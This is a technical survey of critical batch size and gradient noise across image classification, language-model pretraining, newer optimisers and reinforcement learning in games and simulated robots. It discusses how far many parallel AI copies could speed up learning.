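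Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replied with an experiment that avoided both problems. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate for each size. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.5% at a batch size of 256 to 94.9% at 2,048. It then fell to 92.5% at 16,384 and 89.9% at 32,768, even though those models had a lower training loss than the one at 2,048.

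So very large batches can produce worse models, at least with the training schedule Smith and colleagues used. But the model trained with the largest batches went through the same 50,000 photographs about 6,400 times, which gave it many chances to overfit. This is probably a smaller worry for copies that learn from new conversations or new text, because they rarely see an example twice, so their loss on each new batch is a test on unseen material. It would matter more if the copies practised repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks.

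### Fast and slow directions

The training algorithm also changes the limit. Masters and Luschi reported in 2018 that ResNet-8, a small classifier, did worse on CIFAR-10 once batches exceeded 16 images. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that its proportional savings end at 16 with plain gradient descent, but found that they continue to 256 with Nesterov momentum, which takes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. Momentum made no difference at batch sizes where both methods had proportional savings.

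The bowl-shaped loss that Zhang and colleagues studied, called the noisy quadratic model, explains this pattern. In one dimension there is a single weight θ, and the loss is ½hθ², a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The curvature h is large for a steep bowl and small for a shallow one. The gradient is hθ, but the program sees it with random noise of variance c/B, where c is the variance for one example and B is the batch size. A step with learning rate ε therefore gives

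new θ = (1 − εh) × old θ + random error of typical size ε√(c/B)

and after t steps

expected loss = (1 − εh)²ᵗ × starting loss + [1 − (1 − εh)²ᵗ] × εc / (2B(2 − εh))

The first term is what remains of the starting error. The second term rises towards the noise floor, and lowering the learning rate reduces that floor just as increasing the batch size does.

A real network has many directions with very different curvatures, and plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. Suppose there are two, a fast direction with curvature 1 and a slow one with curvature 0.01. The learning rate must stay below 2, or the fast direction overshoots further at every step. Let each direction start with a loss of 1, let the noise variance equal the curvature (as Zhang and colleagues assume), and let the goal be a total loss of 0.01, with the noise floor allowed half of it. The formula then gives:

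| Batch size (examples) | Highest learning rate that meets the goal | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 13,500 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1,470 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 264 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 144 |
| Unlimited | 1.98 | 133 |

With one example per step, the learning rate has to be tiny to keep the noise in the fast direction low, so the slow direction barely moves. A batch ten times larger allows a learning rate about nine times higher and cuts the number of steps by almost as much. At 1,000 examples per step, the noise hardly matters, but the curvature of the fast direction still limits the learning rate, so the slow direction needs more than a hundred steps however large the batch is.

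Momentum helps because steps in a slow direction add up. In a fast direction, the gradient tends to change sign from step to step, so the steps partly cancel. If each step carries over 90% of the previous one, progress in the slow direction is about ten times faster, but the noise floor is also roughly ten times higher. With a small batch, raising the learning rate tenfold would have the same effect, so momentum gains nothing. With a large batch, the learning rate is already near its limit, and only momentum can speed up the slow direction.

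Preconditioning addresses the cause by rescaling each direction separately. Adam does this roughly, one weight at a time, while K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) also estimates how the weights in a layer affect one another. Perfect preconditioning would give both directions in the example a curvature of 1, and a single noiseless step at a learning rate of 1 would then reach the bottom. But at that learning rate, the noise floor in the slow direction would be 200 times higher. A real network has many slow directions, so keeping their combined noise down takes a large batch.

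Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 directions and then trained five kinds of real network on image and text tasks, tuning each algorithm separately at every batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, generally followed by Adam and then momentum. Adam and K-FAC sometimes also reduced the number of steps needed at the smallest batch sizes.

Averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the critical batch size. It reduces the noise floor, so small batches reach the goal in fewer steps, while large batches gain little. A lower critical batch size can therefore mean that an algorithm makes better use of limited experience.

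Momentum and preconditioning raise the critical batch size mainly by cutting the minimum number of steps, so a collective with more experience than it can use reaches its goal sooner. Harder tasks raise it at least partly by needing more data, which does not speed up such a collective.

Researchers still use the noisy quadratic model, and a recent experiment supports its central idea. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) switched a language model partway through training from batches of 128,000 tokens to batches of 2 million, raising the learning rate by a standard rule. The loss became worse than in the original run. They then repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss for most of the run, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it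 by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared near the end, when the learning rate had fallen.

Dang and colleagues also compared five algorithms, retuning each at every batch size. SOAP was best at batches of up to a million tokens, but at 2 million it fell behind Shampoo, another preconditioning method. The best algorithm for ordinary training may therefore not be the best for a collective with far more experience per step, and a limit measured with the ordinary choice may be too low for a collective using a better one.

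## Measurements in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, usually reading each document once. This is the closest available test of what many copies could learn by reading in parallel. The small news-text network of 2018 had a critical batch size of about 100,000 tokens. For newer language models, the figures range from about 400,000 to 17 million tokens. They depend on how much text the model reads and how the researchers define critical batch size, and newer training algorithms may raise them.

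### More text raises the limit, a bigger model hardly does

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. If larger models tolerate larger batches, the cause could be their size or the extra text.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two. (This is not the Zhang group that studied the noisy quadratic model.) They used Adam to train five Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4, a web text dataset. They set a target loss for each model by training it on the Chinchilla amount of text, in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, and measuring its loss on unseen text. They then counted the steps each model needed to reach its target at other batch sizes, from 64 to 16,384 sequences. They defined the critical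 batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling, in which doubling the batch halves the steps.

The step counts fit the curve from the theory, S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B). When Zhang and colleagues let the power of B vary, the best fits lay between 0.97 and 1.07, and the theory gives 1. So a formula that McCandlish and colleagues derived for plain gradient descent also describes Adam on these models. The fits give these values, with batch sizes converted to tokens:

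| Weights | Text (tokens) | Minimum steps | Critical batch size, 20% overhead (tokens) | Critical batch size, original definition (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,290 | 0.38 million | 1.1 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,750 | 0.49 million | 1.7 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,100 | 0.71 million | 2.8 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 0.97 million | 4.0 million |
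| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,900 | 1.3 million | 5.7 million |

From the smallest model to the largest, the training text grows 14-fold, the critical batch size (by the original definition) grows fivefold, and the minimum number of steps grows threefold. More text therefore gives parallel copies more to do at once, but it also lengthens the part of training that they can't divide among themselves.

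When model and text grow together, the 20% limit grows with the 0.47 power of the number of weights, so doubling both raises it by about 39%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger models on the same 3.1 billion tokens as the 151-million-weight one, and the limit grew only with the 0.087 power. A model with eight times the weights could use a batch about 20% larger, compared with 2.7 times as large when the text grew too. They also trained the 302-million-weight model on amounts of text ranging from about a quarter of the Chinchilla amount to four times the Chinchilla amount, and the limit rose about as much as it had when both grew.

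Quadrupling the weights by adding layers gave the same curve as quadrupling them by widening the layers. Changing the sequence length between 512 and 4,096 tokens also made little difference when batch size was measured in tokens. But the step counts are sensitive to tuning. For the largest model with batches of 1,024 sequences, the best setting for averaging the weights over recent steps reached the goal more than 5,000 steps before the second-best setting. That gap is over a tenth of the run, which is large relative to the 20% threshold.

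The theory gives a reason why model size has so little effect on critical batch size. If a developer scales the starting weights and learning rates properly, a network's behaviour approaches a limit as the network gets wider. Any two networks that are wide enough then follow nearly the same loss curve at any batch size, even an unlimited one, so they must have nearly the same critical batch size.

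To explain the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues analysed the much simpler problem of fitting a linear function to D noisy examples, used once each. For a given D, the final error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. A higher ratio removes the error of the starting weights faster but adds more noise. With more examples, a run can remove the starting error at a lower ratio, so the best ratio falls. A trainer can lower the ratio by cutting the learning rate, or by enlarging the batch and keeping the learning rate as high as is stable. Both reach about the same error, but the larger batch takes fewer steps, so the useful batch size grows with the amount of data.

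The best batch size does not always grow with the amount of data. If the starting error shrinks so slowly that it dominates however many examples there are, the best batch is a single example. The 0.47 exponent was measured on web text, and other kinds of experience may have a different exponent or not follow a power law at all. The longest runs used to fit it had only 25 billion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, which is closer to the scale of the largest models, the fitted law gives a batch of about 23 million tokens, but that is an extrapolation by a factor of 400.

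### How the limit moves during one run

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at many points within a single run. They used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public weights and training text.

Their method, branched training, starts several branches with different batch sizes from a saved copy of the model at some point in the run. Late in the run, the batch sizes range from one to eight times the usual 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens. Each branch's learning rate is multiplied by the square root of its batch-size multiple. Each branch then reads 2 billion tokens, so a branch with batches eight times larger takes an eighth as many steps. The loss tends to jump when the batch size changes, and the 2 billion tokens give it time to recover. The researchers then smooth the losses and look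 for the largest batch whose loss is at most 0.01 above that of every smaller batch.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. At Steinhardt's figure of 500 tokens a minute per copy, about 34,000 copies would together read that much in a minute. The curves were similar for the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size has little effect on the critical batch size. The gradient noise scale, measured at points along the same runs, was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

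Some of that gap may come from the branch test, which is very lenient late in a run. Zhang and colleagues doubled the text for their 302-million-weight model twice, and the loss fell by about 0.06 each time. If OLMo improved at a similar rate, reading another 2 billion tokens after the first 500 billion would lower its loss by only about 0.0003, so even a branch that had stopped learning would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. Late in training, the test therefore shows mainly that the model stays stable with larger batches, and measuring how much efficiency it loses requires a long run.

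Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight model with three batch size schedules. Each run covered 608 billion tokens, then 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. One schedule, batch size warm-up, started at 1,024 documents and doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, as the measured limit rose.

| Documents per batch | Steps | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions (bits per byte) |
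|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 157,000 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 39,000 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Batch size warm-up took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower loss. It also did slightly better in three of four comparisons on other collections of text, but slightly worse on test questions. Merrill and colleagues conclude that warm-up does not degrade the model. Each schedule was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

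In the last row, the model trained with batches of 17 million tokens from the first step. It took a quarter as many steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. Loss falls by 0.06 per doubling of text, so about 2% more text would make up the difference. For a run of this length, the law of Zhang and colleagues predicts a 20% limit of only about 6 million tokens.

The two studies also leave open whether the limit keeps rising. Merrill and colleagues show that if it grew with the square root of the tokens read so far, the best fixed batch size would grow with roughly the square root of the run's length, close to the 0.47 power law. But their measurements flatten out, and they say it is unclear whether a flattening limit could produce that law. Zhang and colleagues' runs all ended in the range where OLMo's limit was still rising, so they can't show whether the limit later levels off.

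### One model, several critical batch sizes

The 1.2-billion-weight model of Zhang and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. Its fitted curve is

steps = 3,900 + 43 million / B

where B is the number of 512-token sequences in a batch. To include a tolerance of 0.01 in the loss, applied to a whole run, the table assumes again that the loss falls by 0.06 when the text doubles. A run that ends 0.01 too high then needs about 12% more text to catch up.

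| Definition of the limit | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at most 0.01 higher | 0.85 million | 30,000 | 25 billion |
| 20% more steps than perfect scaling | 1.3 million | 21,000 | 27 billion |
| Twice the minimum steps and data | 5.7 million | 7,800 | 44 billion |
| Steps within 10% of the minimum | 57 million | 4,300 | 244 billion |

The first three definitions are all in use, and their values differ by almost a factor of seven for the same model and the same goal. The fourth is closer to what matters for a collective with more text than it can use. The fourth row needs a fifth as many steps as the second and nine times as much text. But the largest batch in the experiments was about 8 million tokens, so the last row depends on the curve keeping its shape well beyond that size.

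### What newer optimisers change

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For years the usual choice for language models was AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A few strong directions in the gradient tend to dominate the step. Muon keeps the gradient's directions but moves the weights by nearly the same amount along each. Like the preconditioning methods in the noisy quadratic model, it lengthens the step in directions where plain gradient descent is slow.

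In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, Shah, Polloreno and colleagues at Essential AI (2025) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW. They trained a 500-million-weight model at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and also tested models with up to 4 billion weights. Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and this saving stayed constant or increased with batch size.

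They also criticise the usual way of finding a critical batch size, which is to plot steps against batch size on logarithmic scales and look for a kink where the line begins to flatten. Their own plots often had no clear kink, or had several, especially when the target loss was low. A kink also means little without the slope before it. Perfect scaling gives a slope of −1, so if the line is flatter than that before the kink, larger batches were already wasting data.

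A cleaner measure is the largest batch that still reaches the goal with the fewest tokens. Such a batch always exists, but a little noise can change its size a lot, and it doesn't show how token use grows at larger batch sizes. At one target loss on web text, it was 3.5 million tokens for both AdamW and Muon, but above that size Muon's token use rose much more slowly. Shah and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the tokens that two optimisers need at every batch size.

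This criticism matters for a very large collective, which would operate far beyond any kink. The formula of McCandlish and colleagues has a minimum number of steps. Shah and colleagues sketch a curve with no minimum, in which the number of steps keeps falling beyond the critical batch size as some power of the batch size between 0 and −1. If that power were −0.5, a batch a hundred times larger would cut the steps tenfold. The fits of Zhang and colleagues favour a minimum for Adam at batches of up to 8 million tokens. Neither study shows which curve describes Muon at hundreds of millions of tokens.

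*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) includes a small test of a Muon variant that keeps each weight matrix at a fixed overall size. The model had 208 million weights and trained on 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens it was still within 0.004 of the smaller batches, although the run took only about 5,000 steps, compared with 40,000 at 256,000 tokens. By the same rough conversion as before, a loss difference of 0.004 is equivalent to training on about 5% more text. For Adam, the law of Zhang and colleagues predicts a 20% overhead at a batch size of about 0.9 million tokens in a run of this length.

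The largest batches come from NVIDIA, where Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion weights on as many as 3 trillion tokens for *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. Muon and SOAP, a preconditioning method, kept their efficiency per token at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less efficient. SOAP did so only after Khona and colleagues began updating its estimates of how to rescale the gradient at every step. Before that, the estimates lagged behind the gradients at large batch sizes, which caused spikes in the loss.

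A batch of 100 million tokens is less extreme than it looks because the largest of these models are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights belong to separate sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. The 72-billion-weight model sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, so if the load is even, each expert would learn from only about 1.2 million tokens per batch. The parts that all tokens share still process the full batch, and the choice of optimiser matters most there. Batch sizes for such models are therefore hard to compare with those for ordinary models.

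Theory so far predicts changes in Muon's critical batch size better than its value. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, define the critical batch size as the one that reaches a goal with the fewest gradient computations. Their formula includes quantities that a developer can't observe, such as the variance of the gradient, so it can't predict that size, but it can predict the ratio between critical batch sizes under different training settings. A weight decay of 0.5, which shrinks the weights unusually fast, should raise the critical batch size fourfold, and in an image classifier it rose from about 1,024 to 4,096 images. The formula also predicts that stronger momentum lowers Muon's critical batch size, whereas Shallue and colleagues found that momentum extended the range of useful batch sizes for plain gradient descent. A likely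 reason is that Muon's momentum averages the gradients of recent steps, which partly substitutes for a larger batch.

### When the text runs out

All these measurements assume that the model trains on fresh text. But high-quality text is limited, and developers increasingly train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion weights on a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

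For all three model sizes, the best batch was about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens. With batches of 2.1 million tokens, the largest model ended with a loss on new text of 3.124 instead of 2.977. Late in training it fitted the repeated text better than the small-batch model did, so overfitting, rather than slower learning, raised its loss on new text. Batches of 65,000 tokens were also worse than the best size because the many extra steps again led to overfitting.

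Gradient noise is therefore useful when experience repeats, as Smith and colleagues found with photographs. Other measures can provide part of the same benefit. When Min cut the text into new sequences on every pass and shrank the weights that represent individual tokens, the gap between the two batch sizes narrowed from 0.147 to 0.084, and the best batch for the two smaller models rose to 128 sequences.

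Min estimates that with small batches and many passes over the data, a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of unique text could need more than 20 years of training steps to come close to its best result. Min's experiments also showed that, given the same deadline, a smaller batch on fewer chips can reach a lower loss than a larger batch on more chips.

### Steps and seconds

Training time depends on both the number of steps and the time each one takes. Shah and colleagues report that a model with 3.7 billion weights took 20,000 steps of about 8 million tokens each. The run lasted 100 hours on 128 of Google's TPU v5p chips, which works out to 18 seconds per step, or 4,800 steps a day.

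Much larger models need many more tokens. Shah and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.8 million chip-hours. With batches of 17 million tokens, that training would take about 880,000 steps, and finishing in 60 days would allow 6 seconds per step. With batches of 100 million tokens, it would take 148,000 steps, allowing 35 seconds per step over the same 60 days.

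Extra chips can also shorten each step instead of enlarging the batch. In the 3.7-billion-weight run, each chip processed about 65,000 tokens per step. Eight times as many chips could split the same batch and finish a step in a little over 2 seconds, if exchanging data between chips took no extra time. The model would learn the same thing from each step but take about 38,000 steps a day.

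## Reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots

In the experiments so far, every text or image came with its own answer, either the next token or the right label. A copy of an AI at work often gets much less feedback, such as learning that a program it wrote an hour ago has crashed. Reinforcement learning trains a model on outcomes like this. Researchers have mostly used games and simulated robots to test how far averaging helps with this kind of training, since they can run as many attempts at once as their hardware allows. The critical batch sizes they found range from a few hundred frames for a simple video game to many millions for a hard one.

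### Why trial and error is noisy

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, which takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An attempt earns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The simplest training rule is

gradient from one attempt = reward × sum, over its actions, of the direction that makes each action more likely

In reinforcement learning, the program follows the gradient towards more reward. This makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones, because the reward contains no information about which actions earned it.

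Consider a game with 200 moves, each a choice between two options, and a separate weight for each move. The player starts by choosing at random, and only one of the moves affects the result. Training programs usually subtract the average reward first, so a win counts as +½ and a loss as −½. With the usual formula for turning a weight into a probability, each attempt then gives every weight a gradient of either +¼ or −¼. For the 199 irrelevant moves the sign is pure chance. For the decisive move it is always +¼ if the right choice always wins and the wrong one always loses. If the right choice wins only 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, the gradient averages just 1/20. Dividing the variance by the squared length of the true gradient gives the noise scale:

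| Moves in the game | Chance of winning after the right / wrong choice | Noise scale (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% / 40% | 24 |
| 200 | 100% / 0% | 199 |
| 200 | 60% / 40% | 4,999 |

Long games and luck each add to the noise caused by the other. A teacher who pointed out the right choice at the decisive move would remove that noise completely.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar rule for real tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. If an attempt earns a single reward between 0 and 1, and the true gradient doesn't shrink as attempts get longer, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the number of actions.

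One remedy is a critic, a second network that predicts the future reward from each situation. An action then gets credit only if the predicted reward rose after it. With a perfect critic, the 199 irrelevant moves in the example would get no credit. Real critics make errors, though, and averaging over more attempts doesn't remove the ones they make every time.

Wei and colleagues compared methods with and without a critic on a simulated pendulum, using batches of 4 to 65,536 attempts. When attempts lasted 5 actions, the method without a critic beat the one that relied most on its critic at every batch size. At 25 actions it needed batches of 256 attempts to do better, and at 200 actions it needed 65,536. On a more complex simulated runner, it needed 16 attempts at 5 actions and 4,096 at 25, and at 200 actions it only matched the other method. Longer and more complex tasks therefore leave more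 noise for extra copies to average away.

Reinforcement learning also differs from prediction in that the data change as the learner changes. A player that learns a new opening, for example, reaches positions it has never seen. A batch of attempts is therefore a poor guide to a policy very different from the one that produced it, even if the gradient is exact. For this reason, the most common algorithm in this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the policy moves on one batch. It takes several small steps on each batch before gathering fresh experience, but ignores the gradient from an action once that action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction.

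Smaller batches may work better early in training, when the policy changes fast and its data soon go out of date. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), the batch grows as the policy's behaviour settles down, on the hypothesis that precise gradients are then worth the larger batches they need.

### From Atari to Dota

McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes for seven Atari games and for Dota 2, a strategy game in which each player controls a hero. They tested Dota one against one in a small part of the map and five against five on the whole map. They counted batch size in frames, which are single observations of the game.

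| Task | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3 million | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five | not measured | over 8 million | 100,000 | 24 million |

As the theory predicts, harder games have larger values, and the values rise during training. Pong, the easiest of the Atari games, was also easier to learn by these measures. McCandlish and colleagues suspect that the five-a-side game has noisier gradients because it has far more kinds of situations.

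The individual figures are much less certain. The 8 million frames figure is only the batch size the Dota team was using, which McCandlish and colleagues treat as a lower bound because they couldn't do a full set of runs. The noise scale was ten times too low for one-against-one Dota and generally too high for Atari, so the 24 million could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The Dota agents observed the game 7.5 times a second, so 24 million frames are about 37 days of play. A million copies playing at normal speed would gather that many frames in about three seconds.

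McCandlish and colleagues also remark that the noise scale was roughly a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari, but the total number of steps needed to train a Dota agent was "not so much larger". They suggest that much of the extra computation for more powerful models may therefore be parallelisable. This is the most encouraging observation in their paper for a large collective, because it means that a harder task mostly needs more experience at each step, which extra copies can supply. But it rests on one comparison between two games and two training algorithms, and they give no step counts. Dota training also still took many steps. The final agent trained for 180 days on a new batch about every two seconds, or nearly 8 million steps.

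### An eightfold batch for OpenAI Five

That agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained it with PPO on games against itself and, in a fifth of games, against its older versions. Its policy had 159 million weights, and its batches held 1 to 3 million time steps. (A time step is one observation and one action, every fourth frame of the game engine.)

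"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested the effect of batch size directly in shorter runs. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0 and a player rated about 8 points above an opponent wins 80% of the time. The agent needed about 2.5 times as many updates to reach a rating of 175 with batches of 123,000 time steps as with batches of 983,000. If the speedup had been proportional to batch size, it would have needed 8 times as many.

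The trade-off law turns this into an estimate of the critical batch size. The number of steps is proportional to 1 + B_crit/B, so

(1 + B_crit/123,000) / (1 + B_crit/983,000) = 2.5

which gives a B_crit of about 270,000 time steps. At that value the smaller batch needs 3.2 times the minimum number of steps and the larger one 1.3 times. Even an unlimited batch would therefore have reached this rating only 3.2 times faster than the small one. The estimate is of the same order as the noise scale of 100,000 frames that McCandlish and colleagues measured early in five-a-side training.

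The true critical batch size is probably higher. Berner and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size because tuning it for each one was too expensive, and this tends to make large batches look less useful than they are. The result is also sensitive to the speedup, which they estimated from single runs. A speedup of 2 would give a critical batch size of about 160,000 time steps, and a speedup of 4 would give about 740,000.

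The rating of 175 also came early in training, since OpenAI Five eventually passed 250. Larger batches helped more at 175 than at 100, and Berner and colleagues speculate that the speedup might become proportional to batch size later in training. A noise scale in the tens of millions would support this, because the agent's batches of up to 3 million time steps would then have been well below the critical batch size for much of the run. A million simultaneous players could therefore be too few for an expert agent even if they are far too many for a beginner.

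### Old and reused experience

A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, and on OpenAI's machines it could take up to two hours. If each update had waited for every copy to finish its game, the policy could have changed only about twelve times a day. Berner and colleagues therefore ran playing and learning at the same time. At first, each machine sent in its experience only after a complete game. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of steps old, and the gradients computed from it were often useless or even destructive.

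In the final system, each machine sent in 256 time steps at a time, about 34 seconds of play, and fetched new weights about once a minute while the game continued. The learner published a new version of the weights every 32 training steps, and the team aimed to train on experience no more than one version old. To measure the effect of delay, they held experience back in a queue. Experience about eight versions old slowed learning markedly, even though the delay was only a few minutes in a project lasting months.

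A run that trained only on experience from the current version of the agent, and used each piece at most once, needed about as many updates as the ordinary system to reach a rating of 150. But it took nearly three times as long in wall-clock time.

Reusing experience also slowed training, which took about twice as long when the learner used each piece two or three times on average. With about six uses, the agent never got past a rating of 75. Berner and colleagues increased reuse by cutting the number of machines playing games. This also reduced the number of different games in progress, which may explain some of the harm.

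Doubling the number of machines producing experience, so that the learner discarded much of it, gave slightly better results than using each piece of experience once on average. The learner picked experience at random, so when it used each piece once on average, it used some pieces twice and others not at all. Surplus experience made repeats rarer. A collective with more experience than it can average could get a similar small benefit.

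How much an agent can reuse data without learning worse varies with the task. The standard PPO settings for Atari make four passes over each batch. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* that eight passes made the agents worse, but that doubling the number of parallel games fully offset the loss.

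### Many short attempts or a few long ones

The number of copies that gather a given amount of experience matters. On ten Atari games, Mayor and colleagues filled a batch of 1,024 time steps with either 8 copies playing for 128 steps each or 128 copies playing for 8 steps each. Using 128 copies gave better results. They covered a wider range of situations, since neighbouring moments in the same game are nearly alike.

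Simulated robots learning to walk show the same effect. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot on a single graphics chip, holding the batch size fixed while varying the number of robots from 128 to 16,384. Performance declined slowly as the number of robots became too small, because each robot's successive moments were so similar. It dropped sharply when there were too many robots, because each contributed fewer than 25 consecutive time steps, or half a second of walking, which was not enough to connect actions with their effects.

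So more copies with shorter pieces of experience are better, up to a point. Each piece must be long enough to include the consequences of the copy's actions, unless the critic can predict them well. Half a second is enough for a walking robot. A copy working on a project that takes weeks could need much longer pieces, and adding more copies would not shorten them.

Rudin and colleagues say that samples "become repetitive" when the batch is too large. Their best compromise between policy quality and training time was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with batches of about 100,000 to 200,000 time steps. But a batch of a million time steps from 20,000 robots gave the best policy after the same 1,500 updates. The smaller batches were a better compromise only because one chip took so long to simulate 20,000 robots, which would matter less to an operator with many chips.

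### Copies in lockstep

Some apparent limits on learning with many copies disappear when the copies are at different stages of a task. In many robot simulators, all the environments (separate copies of the simulated world) start together and run for a fixed time. If a task lasts 100 time steps and the policy updates every 25, the first batch covers only the first quarter of the task, the next covers only the second quarter, and so on until the environments restart. Each update pulls the policy towards whatever suits that stage, and by the time the environments restart, the policy has partly lost what it learned about the first quarter.

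Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, started the environments at different points in the task, so that every batch included every stage of the task. They measured how long a simulated robot took to learn to stack one cube on another in 70% of attempts. With synchronised starts, adding environments beyond about 1,024 did not speed up training. On a second task, in which a humanoid robot carries a box, training was much slower with 6,144 synchronised environments than with a smaller number. With staggered starts, training time kept falling beyond 6,000 environments on both tasks.

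Adding synchronised environments could not solve the problem, because they all shared the error of seeing only one stage, and averaging does not remove shared errors. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that correlated and shifting experience can also end the benefit of averaging for language models.

Bharthulwar and colleagues measured training time by the clock, including the simulator's time, so the figure of 1,024 is not a critical batch size by the original definition. Staggering made no difference for a walking humanoid, probably because the robot falls over at unpredictable moments and the environments drift apart by themselves. On the cube task, it helped greatly when each update used 4 or 8 time steps per environment, but not when it used 16 or more.

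A real collective of AI copies could easily end up working in lockstep. If a million copies all began month-long projects at the same time, the first updates would contain only the early stages of those projects. A developer who saw no gain from the last 900,000 copies might conclude that the task had a low limit on useful copies, when staggering the projects would have raised that limit.

### Copies that all try the same thing

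In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) found another kind of saturation when they trained simulated robot hands to handle objects. Standard PPO stopped improving beyond a certain batch size, even though better performance was possible. They attribute this to the robot policy drawing its actions at random around a preferred value. Most draws land close to that value, so with tens of thousands of environments, the robots in many of them do nearly the same thing.

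Split and aggregate policy gradients (SAPG) divides 24,576 environments among six policies. Five "followers" learn from their own experience, and one "leader" learns from its own and from a sample of the followers' experience. SAPG reweights the followers' experience according to how likely the leader would have been to take the same actions. The table gives the average number of successes per attempt after 20 billion time steps. The middle column is for an earlier method that also trains several policies, but periodically replaces the worst ones and discards their experience.

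| Task | Standard PPO | Several policies, no sharing of experience | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object and holding it in place | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throwing an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Turning an object to a target position | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |

On two of the three tasks, most of the improvement came simply from having several policies. When Singla and colleagues let every policy learn from all the others, the results were much worse, possibly because the policies became alike.

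Near-duplicate actions are a different problem from synchronised starts. Random draws from one policy have independent errors, so averaging more of them gives a more exact gradient for that policy. But that gradient contains very little information about actions the policy rarely tries. This is the ordinary critical batch size limit, and varying the experience helps because it changes what is being averaged. A million copies could gain in the same way if some of them deliberately tried unusual approaches.

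Too much variety also hurts. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that some of SAPG's followers drifted so far from the leader that their experience was nearly useless to it. They measured this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the reweighted ones. For a robot hand turning a cube, it was 2% of the actual number of samples.

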